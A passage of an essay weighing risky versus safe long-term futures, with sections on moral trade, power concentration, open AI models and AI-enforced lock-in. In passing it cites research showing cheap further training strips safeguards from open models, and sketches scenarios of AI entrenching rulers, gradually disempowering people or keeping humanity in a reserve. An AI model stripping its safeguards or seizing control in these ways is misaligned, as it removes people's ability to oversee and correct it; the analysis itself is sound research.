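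A risky path can also be better when the safe one leads to certain decline. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability*, consider a species with two habitats. In the stable one, the population shrinks by 2% each generation. In the other, it grows by 20% two thirds of the time and shrinks by 30% the rest of the time. A population of 100 that stays in the stable habitat falls to about 13 after 100 generations. Even so, typical growth is highest when about 85% of offspring go to the risky habitat and the rest stay in the stable one.

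In another of their simulations, typical growth stayed at a loss of 5% per generation while the good years became better and rarer. More populations then survived for 100 generations, although all would eventually die out. Average growth also rose, so the greater spread wasn't the only reason more survived. Still, the result shows that the path with the best typical growth doesn't always offer the best chance of surviving to a given date.

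Risk-taking can even maximise long-run growth if success is hard to lose. Peters and Adamou describe a process in which fluctuations shrink as wealth grows, so that high wealth is "sticky". Poor people have a strong reason to gamble in this process because, once rich, they will probably stay rich. Lock-in could make a near-best future sticky in the same way, but it could also make a dystopia sticky.

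## Dividing power among groups with different values

Suppose four equally powerful groups with different values compete for total control of the future. Each group has a 25% chance of getting everything. If the groups instead divide the available resources equally, each gets a quarter for certain. The contest is a probability mixture of four futures, one for each group, while the division realizes all four together on a smaller scale.

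If each group considers the others' shares worthless but harmless, the contest and the division are both worth 0.25 on a linear view. On a bounded view, the contest is still worth 0.25, but the division is worth almost exactly 1, because a quarter of the 10²² star systems within reach is vastly more than common-sense utopia needs.

Risk aversion about value itself also favours dividing power. With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 25% chance of everything scores 0.06 on a linear view, while a guaranteed quarter scores 0.25. Even someone with a linear view and no risk aversion should prefer to divide power if fighting for control could destroy what is at stake. A 20% chance that the fighting kills everyone would reduce the value of the contest from 0.25 to 0.20.

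*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that groups might divide space into territories, roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. On a linear view, such a future could have almost any value between 0 and 1, depending on how much territory goes to groups that use it in the best way. Raising their share from 25% to 26% would be worth as much as raising their chance of total victory by one percentage point. On a bounded view, that increase would add almost nothing.

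### When one group produces harm

The division looks worse if some groups use their shares to do harm. Suppose a group with 1% of the power wants to fill its territory with suffering, and each of its stars would be as bad as everyone else's are good. Each side's chance of total victory in a contest equals its share of power, and in a division it gets that share of the stars.

| How the view counts value | Contest | Division |
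|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ceiling and floor, joint aggregation | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Ceiling and floor, separate aggregation | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Ceiling only, separate aggregation | −99 | −99 |

The last row again uses −10,000 for the worst feasible future, so a 1% share of the stars is as bad as a 1% chance of all of them. The largest difference is in the third row, where misery on 1% of the stars cancels everything good on the rest. The contest offers a 99% chance of avoiding that misery altogether.

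A division that also prevented the harmful group from creating suffering would be worth 0.99 on the linear view and almost exactly 1 on the others. These views therefore favor a plural future with enforced limits over one where each group does as it likes with its own share. But the groups would have to agree on what counts as harm, and someone would need enough power to stop it.

### Moral trade

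Groups can often do better by trading than by keeping their own shares. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other values much more, and both think the world is better as a result.

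People with opposite views on an issue can trade too. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since their donations would largely cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which they both support. The deal can work even if each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then see the original donations as worth a net $500 to their own side, so they should accept if a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for their campaign.

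Suppose that two people would achieve more by working together on one project, but each would rather work alone than join the other's. Ord suggests that they could toss a coin to choose the project, or that the person whose project they choose could redirect some donations to a charity the other prefers. A compromise can therefore include a gamble, but side payments usually give both people more than a lottery does.

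Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies the idea to whole galaxies. In its example, most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, the utilitarians lose only one 20-billionth of what they could have had, and the majority loses almost nothing it values. Without trade, a minority with 1% of the resources would achieve about 1% of the best feasible value by its own standards.

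The minority needs something to offer in return. If the majority cares more about what is close and soon, the minority could give up nearby resources for distant ones, or goods available now for goods available much later. *Stratified Utopia* discusses a similar outcome, in which the resources near Earth are used for ordinary values such as friendship and raising children, while distant galaxies and the far future are used for more exotic values such as maximising total wellbeing.

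Groups can also share the same resources. If hedonists want bliss and others want wisdom, both groups may prefer a society of blissful and wise people to an equal split of the territory. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good". A few people who care about digital minds could also pay everyone else to treat those minds well, if doing so is cheap.

Compromise is more promising because it doesn't require everyone to agree. Forethought considers it the most likely route to a near-best future, as long as a meaningful minority holds the correct moral view and acts on it. Weighted by power, that minority could perhaps be as small as one person in a million.

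Trust is the main practical obstacle today. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet, and also that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord thinks that receipts, penalties and money held in escrow can help with the first problem, but contract law can't help with the second. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable and to find beneficial deals at very little cost. That would let Victoria verify what Paul does, though it might still be hard to tell what he would have done without the deal.

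### The limits of trade

Trade achieves much less when groups with linear views want the same resources for different purposes. A hedonist who wants to fill the universe with one kind of experience gains little by trading with a hedonist who prefers another kind. Forethought compares them to two people who care about worship but serve different gods. Either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other.

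Without gains from trade, the value of a divided future on a linear view equals the share of resources controlled by the groups that hold that view. If that share is 10%, the future is worth 0.1, far more than the 0.0001 for common-sense utopia but well below the 0.61 that the safe option's moderate future must be worth to match the upside-focused option. Someone with a linear view would therefore prefer a safely divided future to the upside-focused option only if those groups controlled more than about 61% of the resources.

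Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred is an altruist, altruists would then make up about a tenth of those competing for distant galaxies. But very rich people might also want more galaxies for selfish reasons, such as collecting them.

Threats are a more serious danger, because they can make a plural future worse than one without trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Unbreakable contracts would help honest traders, but they could also make such threats credible by committing Alice to act on them.

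Spending 1% of all resources on carrying out threats would have the same effect as giving that 1% to a harmful group. Extortion would also take some resources from people with good values even if nobody ever carried out a threat, since they are probably less willing to make threats themselves. Forethought finds that if threats consume even a small but meaningful share of resources, a near-best future is likely only on bounded views that subtract harms from goods before applying the ceiling and don't give harms much extra weight. If people can prevent threats, the main remaining problem is competition between linear views. However, it isn't obvious that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

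Majority rule can also stop people from using their own resources as they wish. Suppose that a minority controls 40% of the galaxies and wants to create minds very different from ours. If the majority bans such minds, the value of the future falls from 0.4 to nearly zero on the minority's linear view, while the majority may gain very little. A right to buy an exemption would solve the problem in many cases, though not if the majority regards the minds as victims.

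The timing of an agreement also matters. People who are not yet rich may gladly give up distant galaxies in return for security and comfort. Once they have both, they may mainly want more galaxies, which would make a deal harder to reach. This is a reason to agree early, but an early agreement also binds later generations to decisions made by people who knew less.

Finally, trade can't help a moral view that nobody in power holds. If one person in a hundred has the correct view, a dictator chosen at random has a 1% chance of holding it. Among ten randomly chosen rulers, there is about a 10% chance that at least one holds it, and among a thousand it is nearly certain. Without trade, the view's expected share of resources is 1% in every case, so if the view is linear, spreading power helps only by making it more likely that someone who holds the view can trade. If the view is bounded, even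 a small share may be enough without trade.

*Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* argues that the combined values of many people are more moderate and more reliably benevolent than those of one random individual. Real dictators, who have to fight their way to total control, are likely to be worse than a random individual.

### Paretotopia

Even if trade would benefit everyone, a powerful group might still prefer to take everything by force. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that very rapid growth would weaken this temptation. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he asks what would happen if humanity had a thousand times as many resources. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone would be better off than today and almost no one worse off.

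A later essay with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, compares taking half of the expanded resources with taking 90%. Suppose two countries each own half of the world's wealth and have logarithmic utility. After thousandfold growth, an equal split makes a country 1,000 times richer, and a 90% share makes it 1,800 times richer. Using natural logarithms, its utility rises by 6.9 with an equal split and by 7.5 with a 90% share.

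Suppose a failed attempt to take 90% leads to a conflict that leaves both countries as rich as they are today. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 8%. If total wealth grew by only half, the attempt would be worthwhile with a chance of failure as high as 59%. Growth makes grabbing less attractive because each side has much more to lose and only slightly more to gain.

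The argument is weaker for anyone whose utility is linear in resources. For them, even after thousandfold growth, trying to take 90% is worthwhile up to a 44% chance of failure. Growth therefore does less to reconcile people who want as many galaxies as possible than people with ordinary ambitions.

Drexler also acknowledges in his essay that thousandfold growth can't give everyone higher status than their neighbours or satisfy a desire for power over other people. He adds that countries may grab resources because they fear what a rival will do with them. He claims that defences can keep everyone secure even when some are much richer than others, but leaves the details for elsewhere. This claim is important because a country that expects an attack may fight no matter how rich it could become in peace.

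### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill argued for a plural society in *On Liberty* (1859), long before anyone proposed dividing galaxies among groups with different values. He thought that while people remain imperfect, there should be different "experiments of living", and that everyone should be free to try them as long as they don't injure others. People would then learn from practice what each way of life is worth. Mill also considered individuality part of a good life, so he valued freedom for more than what it teaches.

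In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that people have many genuine goals, that these goals can conflict, and that no common measure can always settle the conflict. Liberty may conflict with equality, for example, and people who choose one lose something of real value. If Berlin is right, some futures are not comparable, which violates the completeness condition behind the scale from 0 to 1. There may then be no single best feasible future to aim for. This wouldn't directly imply that many groups should hold power, but a ruler who imposed one ideal on everyone couldn't claim that this ideal included everything good.

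In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a framework for utopia in which people with different values may form communities around their own ideals but may not force those ideals on anyone else. A community can have strict internal rules as long as people join voluntarily and can leave. A minimal state protects this arrangement.

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revisits the framework for a world with transformative AI. The freedom to leave gives little protection to a digital mind that was designed to be content to serve, or to one that has no other computer to run on. The framework would need rules about which minds a community may create, and those rules would conflict with some communities' ideals.

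Mill, Berlin and Nozick could assume that a failed community would mostly harm its own members and those nearby. That assumption fails if one community's mistake can kill everyone, because no other community would survive to learn from it.

### Many actors, many chances of catastrophe

Suppose that 100 independent actors each have a 0.1% chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

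1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Over ten years, the total risk is about 63%. A single actor with the same annual risk would have only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time.

Reducing the number of actors from 100 to ten lowers the annual risk to about 1%. Making each of the 100 actors ten times safer has the same effect, so concentrating control is not the only solution. Both calculations assume that the actors' mistakes are independent. If all the actors would make the same mistake in the same year, the total risk is 0.1%, so the correlation that undermines diversification lowers the risk here.

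Nor is each actor's risk fixed. Competition may lead actors to take shortcuts, while rivals may also watch one another and expose dangerous behaviour.

In 2019, Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, quoted in full in the LessWrong summary *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*. According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things nearly everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives are so diverse that some would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

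Bostrom imagines inventions as balls drawn from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that destroys civilisation by default. In his "easy nukes" example, almost anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Better policing could address that danger. Other black balls would require cooperation between governments, because the danger would come from states with a reason to strike first, or from many actors who each do a little damage.

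Bostrom defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting global output by more than half for over a decade. Civilisation might recover from such a disaster, so the hypothesis could be true without showing that humanity should accept permanent losses to avoid one.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) considers a worse possibility, a "recipe for ruin", which is a simple, cheap method that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one under existing institutions, and that superintelligence would lead them to discover it sooner. He admits that this belief rests partly on intuition, and that physicists and chemists tend to find it more plausible than economists do.

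Whether a method leads to ruin also depends on the defences people already have. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is immune. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) therefore treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. By 1960, the great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, but only by spending a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, bioengineering may allow much smaller groups to cause enormous destruction.

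This version is more useful than a yes-or-no hypothesis because it lets people compare ways of lowering the risk. Societies deal with fire by building with less flammable materials, installing alarms and training firefighters, rather than by making matches safe. The United States alone was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. Protecting buildings from airborne disease might similarly allow many groups to keep their freedom. But this approach would fail if someone developed a weapon that nobody could defend against.

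### The price of a world government

*Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the downside of central control with a hypothetical case called Strong World Government. In it, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

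If the future without the government is worth 1 when humanity survives, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The government is therefore worse, although someone who wanted only to minimise existential risk would choose it.

The result depends on the danger being temporary. If the 1% risk returned every century, the chance of survival without the government would be 0.951 after five centuries and 0.941 after six. If most of the future's value lies beyond that point, the government is worth a 5% loss of that value if the danger would last six centuries or more. If 100 actors together create a 9.5% annual risk of extinction, removing that risk for one year is worth more than 5% of the future's value.

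Both the 1% and the 5% are assumptions, and the 5% is especially hard to estimate. The 5% also applies only if the government is permanent. A government that gave up its powers once defences were good enough would barely reduce the value of the long-run future. If it had some chance of becoming permanent, it would still be worthwhile against a temporary 1% risk as long as that chance was below 20%. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends explicit reauthorisation clauses in major international laws, which might help, although a government strong enough to prevent all terrorism might also be strong enough to ignore them.

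A world government could do much more than 5% damage. Even a 0.5% chance of it turning into a dystopia worth −1 would cancel the benefit of removing a 1% extinction risk.

Nielsen shares this worry about surveillance. It has helped to control fire, disease and nuclear materials, but it also gives the people who run it power over the people they watch. He wants methods that detect dangers without requiring anyone to trust a central authority. For example, cryptography could let companies check DNA orders for dangerous sequences without revealing the rest of a customer's research. He thinks such methods are promising, but that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system of this kind.

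These methods matter because many groups can share the future's resources even if only a few have the means of mass destruction. Thousands of groups could own territory and follow their own values while no single group could build a pandemic virus. The difficulty is giving someone enough power to prevent catastrophe but not enough to take the groups' territory.

### One AI project or many

The same conflict arises over who should build the most powerful AI. A single project would have no rivals, so it could spend more time on safety, and inspectors would have fewer places to watch. But its leaders might use the AI to take control of the state.

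Dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. An AI that could do their jobs would remove this check, especially if it obeyed only a few people. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* warns of a world where a single sociopath wanting something to happen is enough to make it happen.

Suppose that each AI project has an independent 1% chance of causing extinction. Humanity then has about a 90% chance of surviving ten projects and a 99% chance of surviving one. Suppose also that if humanity survives the single project, there is a 10% chance that the project's leaders seize permanent power. Let a free future have a value of 1. If a future under the leaders' control had no value, ten projects would be slightly better, with an expected value of 0.90 against 0.89. If it were worth half as much as a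 free future, one project would be better, by 0.94 to 0.90. The two options are equally good when the seized future is worth about 14% as much as a free one.

The numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. People have a reason to prefer one project if they expect AI accidents to be likely and human rulers to be tolerable, and several projects if they expect the reverse. A seizure of power matters unusually much on a linear view, because a dictator who doesn't share one's values is almost as bad as extinction. But on a bounded view, a dictator who allowed most people to live well might lose little of the future's value.

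Recent writing from Forethought favours spreading power. *Convergence and Compromise* treats concentrated power as one of the main obstacles to moral trade. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, recommends that no single country or company should dominate the institutions that govern human-level AI.

Having several AI projects doesn't guarantee that power stays divided. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until one project could overpower the rest. Competition may also reward bad behaviour. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* points out that more powerful tools increase the advantage of whichever group is most willing to grab them.

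A single project could also divide control among several countries, with each able to block a major training run or deployment and none able to direct the AI alone. This would keep the number of dangerous sites low while giving many people a say. But rivals would have to agree on rules before one of them is clearly ahead, and if the project's internal checks failed, nobody outside it would be able to resist.

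### Open and restricted models

Developers can spread AI even more widely by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model, and its developer can't take it back.

Supporters of open models argue that broad access prevents a few companies or governments from controlling everyone else, and that many people with powerful AI can find and repair weaknesses faster than a small group could. They can point to a long record of technologies that caused accidents and crimes but improved most lives, and to the catastrophes that governments with unchecked power caused in the twentieth century. This history is stronger evidence than any thought experiment about future weapons. But none of those technologies let individuals kill millions of people, so the record may be a poor guide to one that does.

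Some evidence suggests that restrictions built into an open model don't last. Nielsen describes research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, which found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open language model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen expects the same weakness in biological models. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. This made the model bad at designing such viruses, but the developers published the model and its training code, so others could probably restore the ability by adding the missing data.

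Even rare misuse matters when there are many users. If a million people have access to a dangerous capability, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year, the annual risk is again about 9.5%. For a model that can only help people write software or essays, that chance may be zero, in which case restricting the model would concentrate power for no benefit.

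Decisions about access therefore need to consider each capability separately. A developer could publish a general model but limit a tool for designing viruses to laboratories that accept inspection. The developer can release the tool later if defences against engineered viruses improve, but nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copied it. However, developers and governments that profit from a restriction shouldn't be the only ones to decide when it ends, since they would have an incentive to keep finding new dangers to justify it.

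## Whether a moderate future would last

The safety-focused option includes a 90% chance of common-sense utopia. This assumes that a moderate society can arise and stay moderate. Some philosophers think that nearly all surviving civilisations end up with a future that is either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Even if those philosophers are wrong, competition, AI or slow changes in custom might push a moderate society to either extreme.

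### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom's Maxipok rule tells anyone pursuing the impartial good to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule therefore sorts all futures into two classes, and what it recommends depends on where a permanent common-sense utopia belongs:

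| | Chance of an OK outcome if common-sense utopia is OK | Chance if it is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused option | 95% | 5% |
| Upside-focused option | 70% | 70% |

On a bounded view that values common-sense utopia at 0.8, that future is clearly OK, so Maxipok favours the safe option. On a linear view, staying around one star forever is a drastic loss, so Maxipok favours the gamble. Comparing expected values gives the same result in both cases. Maxipok can go wrong when the moderate future has a middling value. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.4 and still counts as OK, Maxipok favours the safe option even though the gamble has the higher expected value. The gamble's 70% chance of a near-best future adds 0.70 and its 10% chance of dystopia subtracts 0.10, giving 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the safe option.

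Middling values would hardly matter if they almost never occurred. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the name Dichotomy to the assumption that the values of possible futures cluster either near zero or very high, with little probability in between, and that nothing we do can move a future out of these clusters.

The paper also divides an action's effect into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript *x* marks their values if someone takes the action, and *b* their values if that person wastes the time or money instead. With catastrophe valued at 0, the gain in expected value is

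(*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b* + *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*)

The first part is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. Suppose a policy raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 91% and the value of the surviving future from 0.50 to 0.52. Its existential impact is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, and its trajectory impact is 0.91 × 0.02 = 0.018, more than three times as large. The strong world government that removes a 1% extinction risk but loses 5% of the future's value has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05.

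If Dichotomy is true, *Kₓ* and *K_b* are nearly equal whatever anyone does, so the second part disappears and Maxipok is close to correct.

### Do good societies become the best ones?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90% of it. Common-sense utopia would then lead to something far better, and a person with a linear view could happily choose it.

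The paper's main counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. This ruler might discover what is morally best and not care. If nobody can know what is morally best without being motivated to pursue it, the ruler could avoid learning it to protect their present aims. Less extreme societies might fail too, because their members get morality wrong, put their own interests first, or are bound by earlier decisions.

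One argument for convergence applies even if people are mostly selfish. Suppose a person gets ln(*x*) units of utility from spending *x* on themselves and 0.001*y* from spending *y* on making the world better. They will spend the first 1,000 units on themselves, because up to that point each extra unit adds more than 0.001 to their utility. They will spend the rest on making the world better, so with 500 units they give nothing and with a million they give 99.9%. If most people care even slightly about doing good, a rich enough civilisation might devote nearly everything to it.

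But people with great wealth will spend it on whichever desires don't run out, and those need not be moral. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions people who want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive is satisfied on succeeding, but a thousand people who all want this can compete for any amount of resources. Moral desires can also be misguided, such as the desire to build endless temples to a favoured god.

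A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that moral motives might still lead to similar outcomes. People who want to do whatever is right, and are unsure what that is, have a reason to pool their evidence, and theorems about rational agreement suggest that their opinions will then converge. Two people who simply want to help chickens and cows, respectively, have no such reason. The theorems assume that people start from the same prior probabilities, which is doubtful for moral questions, and even if opinions did converge, they might converge on a mistake.

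The same commenter questioned whether dividing space among different groups counts against Dichotomy. With many groups, the successes and failures average out. Suppose each group has an independent 50% chance of using its share perfectly and otherwise wastes it. With four groups, the total could easily be anywhere from 0 to 1, but with a million it will almost certainly be within 0.002 of 0.5. The only remaining uncertainty is then whether humanity survives to divide the territory.

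This would be a strange Dichotomy, because its upper cluster consists of moderate futures. It also requires the groups' chances of success to be fixed. But a law on the treatment of digital minds that every group inherited could raise each group's chance from 50% to 60%, which would also raise the total.

A more general objection to Dichotomy is that nobody knows which of these theories is true. If one theory predicts two clusters and another an even spread, someone who takes both seriously should expect many futures in the middle. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the reply that the theory with two clusters should dominate because it makes the best futures much better. For example, the best use of resources might be ten times as good as ordinary uses on one theory and a thousand times as good on another. But by the same reasoning, theories with multiples of a hundred thousand or ten billion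 would dominate in turn if confidence in them fell more slowly than the multiples grew, and the average across theories would have no limit.

Cotton-Barratt objected in the forum discussion that the paper argues against too strong a position. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and showing that it sometimes fails doesn't provide a better one. Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible, limited to things people could lock in whose predictable long-term effects lead away from the best outcomes. He suggests that most of these would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been without the lock-in, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves. He accepts exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that will use its half well and one that won't.

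The weaker claim fits the multiplicative model, in which one permanent flaw removes most of a future's value. It fits bounded views badly because, on those views, locking in common-sense utopia would lose only a fifth of the best feasible value. It matters for moderate futures because it is an objection only to making them permanent, not to their lasting a long time.

### What AI researchers expect

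Surveys offer some evidence about whether experts expect two extremes. AI Impacts, a research project, regularly questions people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked about the long-run effect on humanity of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the answers of 2,704 researchers:

| Effect on humanity | Average probability | Median probability |
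|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good overall | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad overall | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 9% | 5% |

The three middle outcomes together get an average probability of 68%. Many individual respondents were unsure, so the average doesn't only reflect disagreement between confident optimists and confident pessimists. In the same survey, nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

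The next survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023. The average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random to check for effects the wording may have on the answers, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023, all three versions had medians of 5% or 10%.

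These figures aren't comparable with the 9% in the table, because the newer question adds disempowerment and the older one assumes that highly capable machines arrive. The new survey also had a response rate of only 10%, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

Other experts have estimated nearer-term dangers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists considered 24 AI risks over five years and, for each one, divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave weight to both the middle levels and the worst one, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports, and judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which civilisation would survive,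 and the scale did not include benefits.

None of this tests Dichotomy directly. Respondents judged what would be good for humanity in ordinary terms, and an outcome that is good overall in that sense could fall anywhere from almost worthless to nearly perfect on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future. The surveys do show that most researchers expect neither utopia nor ruin from AI. Lovre's personal essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* gives reasons for that expectation. Weaker AIs may change the world, and make it more resilient, before any system could take it over. AIs may be superhuman in mathematics and unremarkable elsewhere, people may find it easy to trade with them, and humanity may never attempt anything as ambitious as working out its ideal values. The future would then remain a compromise among many parties, as the present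 is.

### Lock-in by AI

A compromise among many parties lasts only while none of them can end it. Every past ruler has died, and successors have reinterpreted or abandoned their aims. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove this limit. People could give a human-level AI the task of enforcing a constitution. As *Beyond Existential Risk* summarises the argument, such a system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and reload an original version to check that its goals hadn't changed.

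A temporary advantage could be enough to start the process. A dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and have this kind of AI before those twenty are over. In the December 2024 survey reported by Portfolio, about 70% of the researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals.

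Lock-in could also preserve a moderate society, if the constitution described one. But the constitution would likely be written by a group strong enough to bind everyone forever, and a group that strong no longer needs to compromise, so it is less likely to choose a moderate society.

The best objection is that a mind can keep its goals and still change what it does. The forum commenter who raised the point about pooled evidence notes that an AI would keep learning about the world, and that what it learned could completely change its plans. Its concepts could also shift. If a constitution protects "persons", the enforcer must decide whether new kinds of minds are persons, and a long series of reasonable decisions might lead far from what the founders meant. Rational agents also sometimes have reason to act at random, and chance behaviour could eventually make it possible to leave the moderate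 future.

Random errors are easier to fix than a shift in meaning shared by every copy of a system. If one system makes a mistake in 1 in 1,000 decisions, three independent copies that vote will make a wrong majority decision about 3 times in a million, and eleven copies almost never will. Voting does not correct a shared shift in meaning. Even a very low chance of collapse also adds up over cosmic periods. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of collapse each year has a half-life of about 700,000 years, which is short compared with the billions of years that galaxies last but ample time to settle other star systems. If defenders there have a large advantage over attackers, which *Beyond Existential Risk* describes as plausible because of the distances involved, the first division of territory could outlast the regime that made it.

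Someone might go further and doubt that anything short of extinction has permanent effects, since dictatorships and world wars have always faded. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this doubt wouldn't support Maxipok, because it would favour preventing only the end of civilisation, and an AI that replaced humanity would not end civilisation in the relevant sense. The doubt doesn't help a defender of moderate futures either, because a moderate future would fade too.

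### Losing control gradually

People could lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI takes over these roles, this dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to look after human interests.

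The changes reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI makes more money and can spend some of it on lobbying. A government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has less to fear from a general strike and more reason to listen to the lobbyists. AI-made news and entertainment may then persuade people that the arrangement is good for them. Every step could be legal, profitable and popular, and each AI could do exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could still be a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction.

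If the AIs do what people ask, however, voters could use them as advisers to see the trend early, then tax automated companies and share the proceeds while they still have the votes to do so. Norway is an encouraging example, because its government receives a large income from oil and gas and is as accountable to its citizens as any. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army. The objection holds only if people act before they lose their leverage, and competition between countries gives each a reason to automate first and deal with the consequences later.

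Disempowerment would not necessarily make human life miserable. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI keeps our species alive as we keep giant pandas. People in such a reserve might live in something close to common-sense utopia, but they could no longer change it, and the value of everything outside the reserve would depend on the AI.

### Too much selection or too little

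Competition can erode a moderate society even if people remain in charge. Suppose that most groups spend some of their wealth on art, leisure and care for animals, and grow by 1.8% a year. A few groups, which start with 1% of all resources, spend nothing on these things and grow by 2%. Without attacking anyone, the faster-growing groups will own half of everything after about 2,300 years and 99% after 4,600.

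*Beyond Existential Risk* doubts that such forces make any outcome inevitable, because future people will probably understand them and could agree to restrain them. A global ruler would also face no competition. The mechanism is limited too, since growth differences stop mattering once all the territory has owners who can defend it. A group that cares about animals or art can also save now and spend later, and so grow as fast as anyone else while keeping its values. Competition does the most damage to groups that can't wait to spend and can't make binding agreements.

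The economist Robin Hanson worries about the reverse problem. He argues that for most of history, thousands of small, poor cultures competed, and those with harmful customs shrank or copied their neighbours. Modern cultures are few, large and rich, so harmful customs no longer have quick consequences, while norms change faster than ever. Cultures can therefore drift into habits that slowly undermine them. Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. If women have 1.4 children on average, each generation is about two thirds the size of the one before, and after ten generations a population of eight billion would fall to about 140 million. If this continues, he expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to come to dominate the world. There are roughly 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles about every 20 years. At that rate, they would reach eight billion in under three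 centuries.

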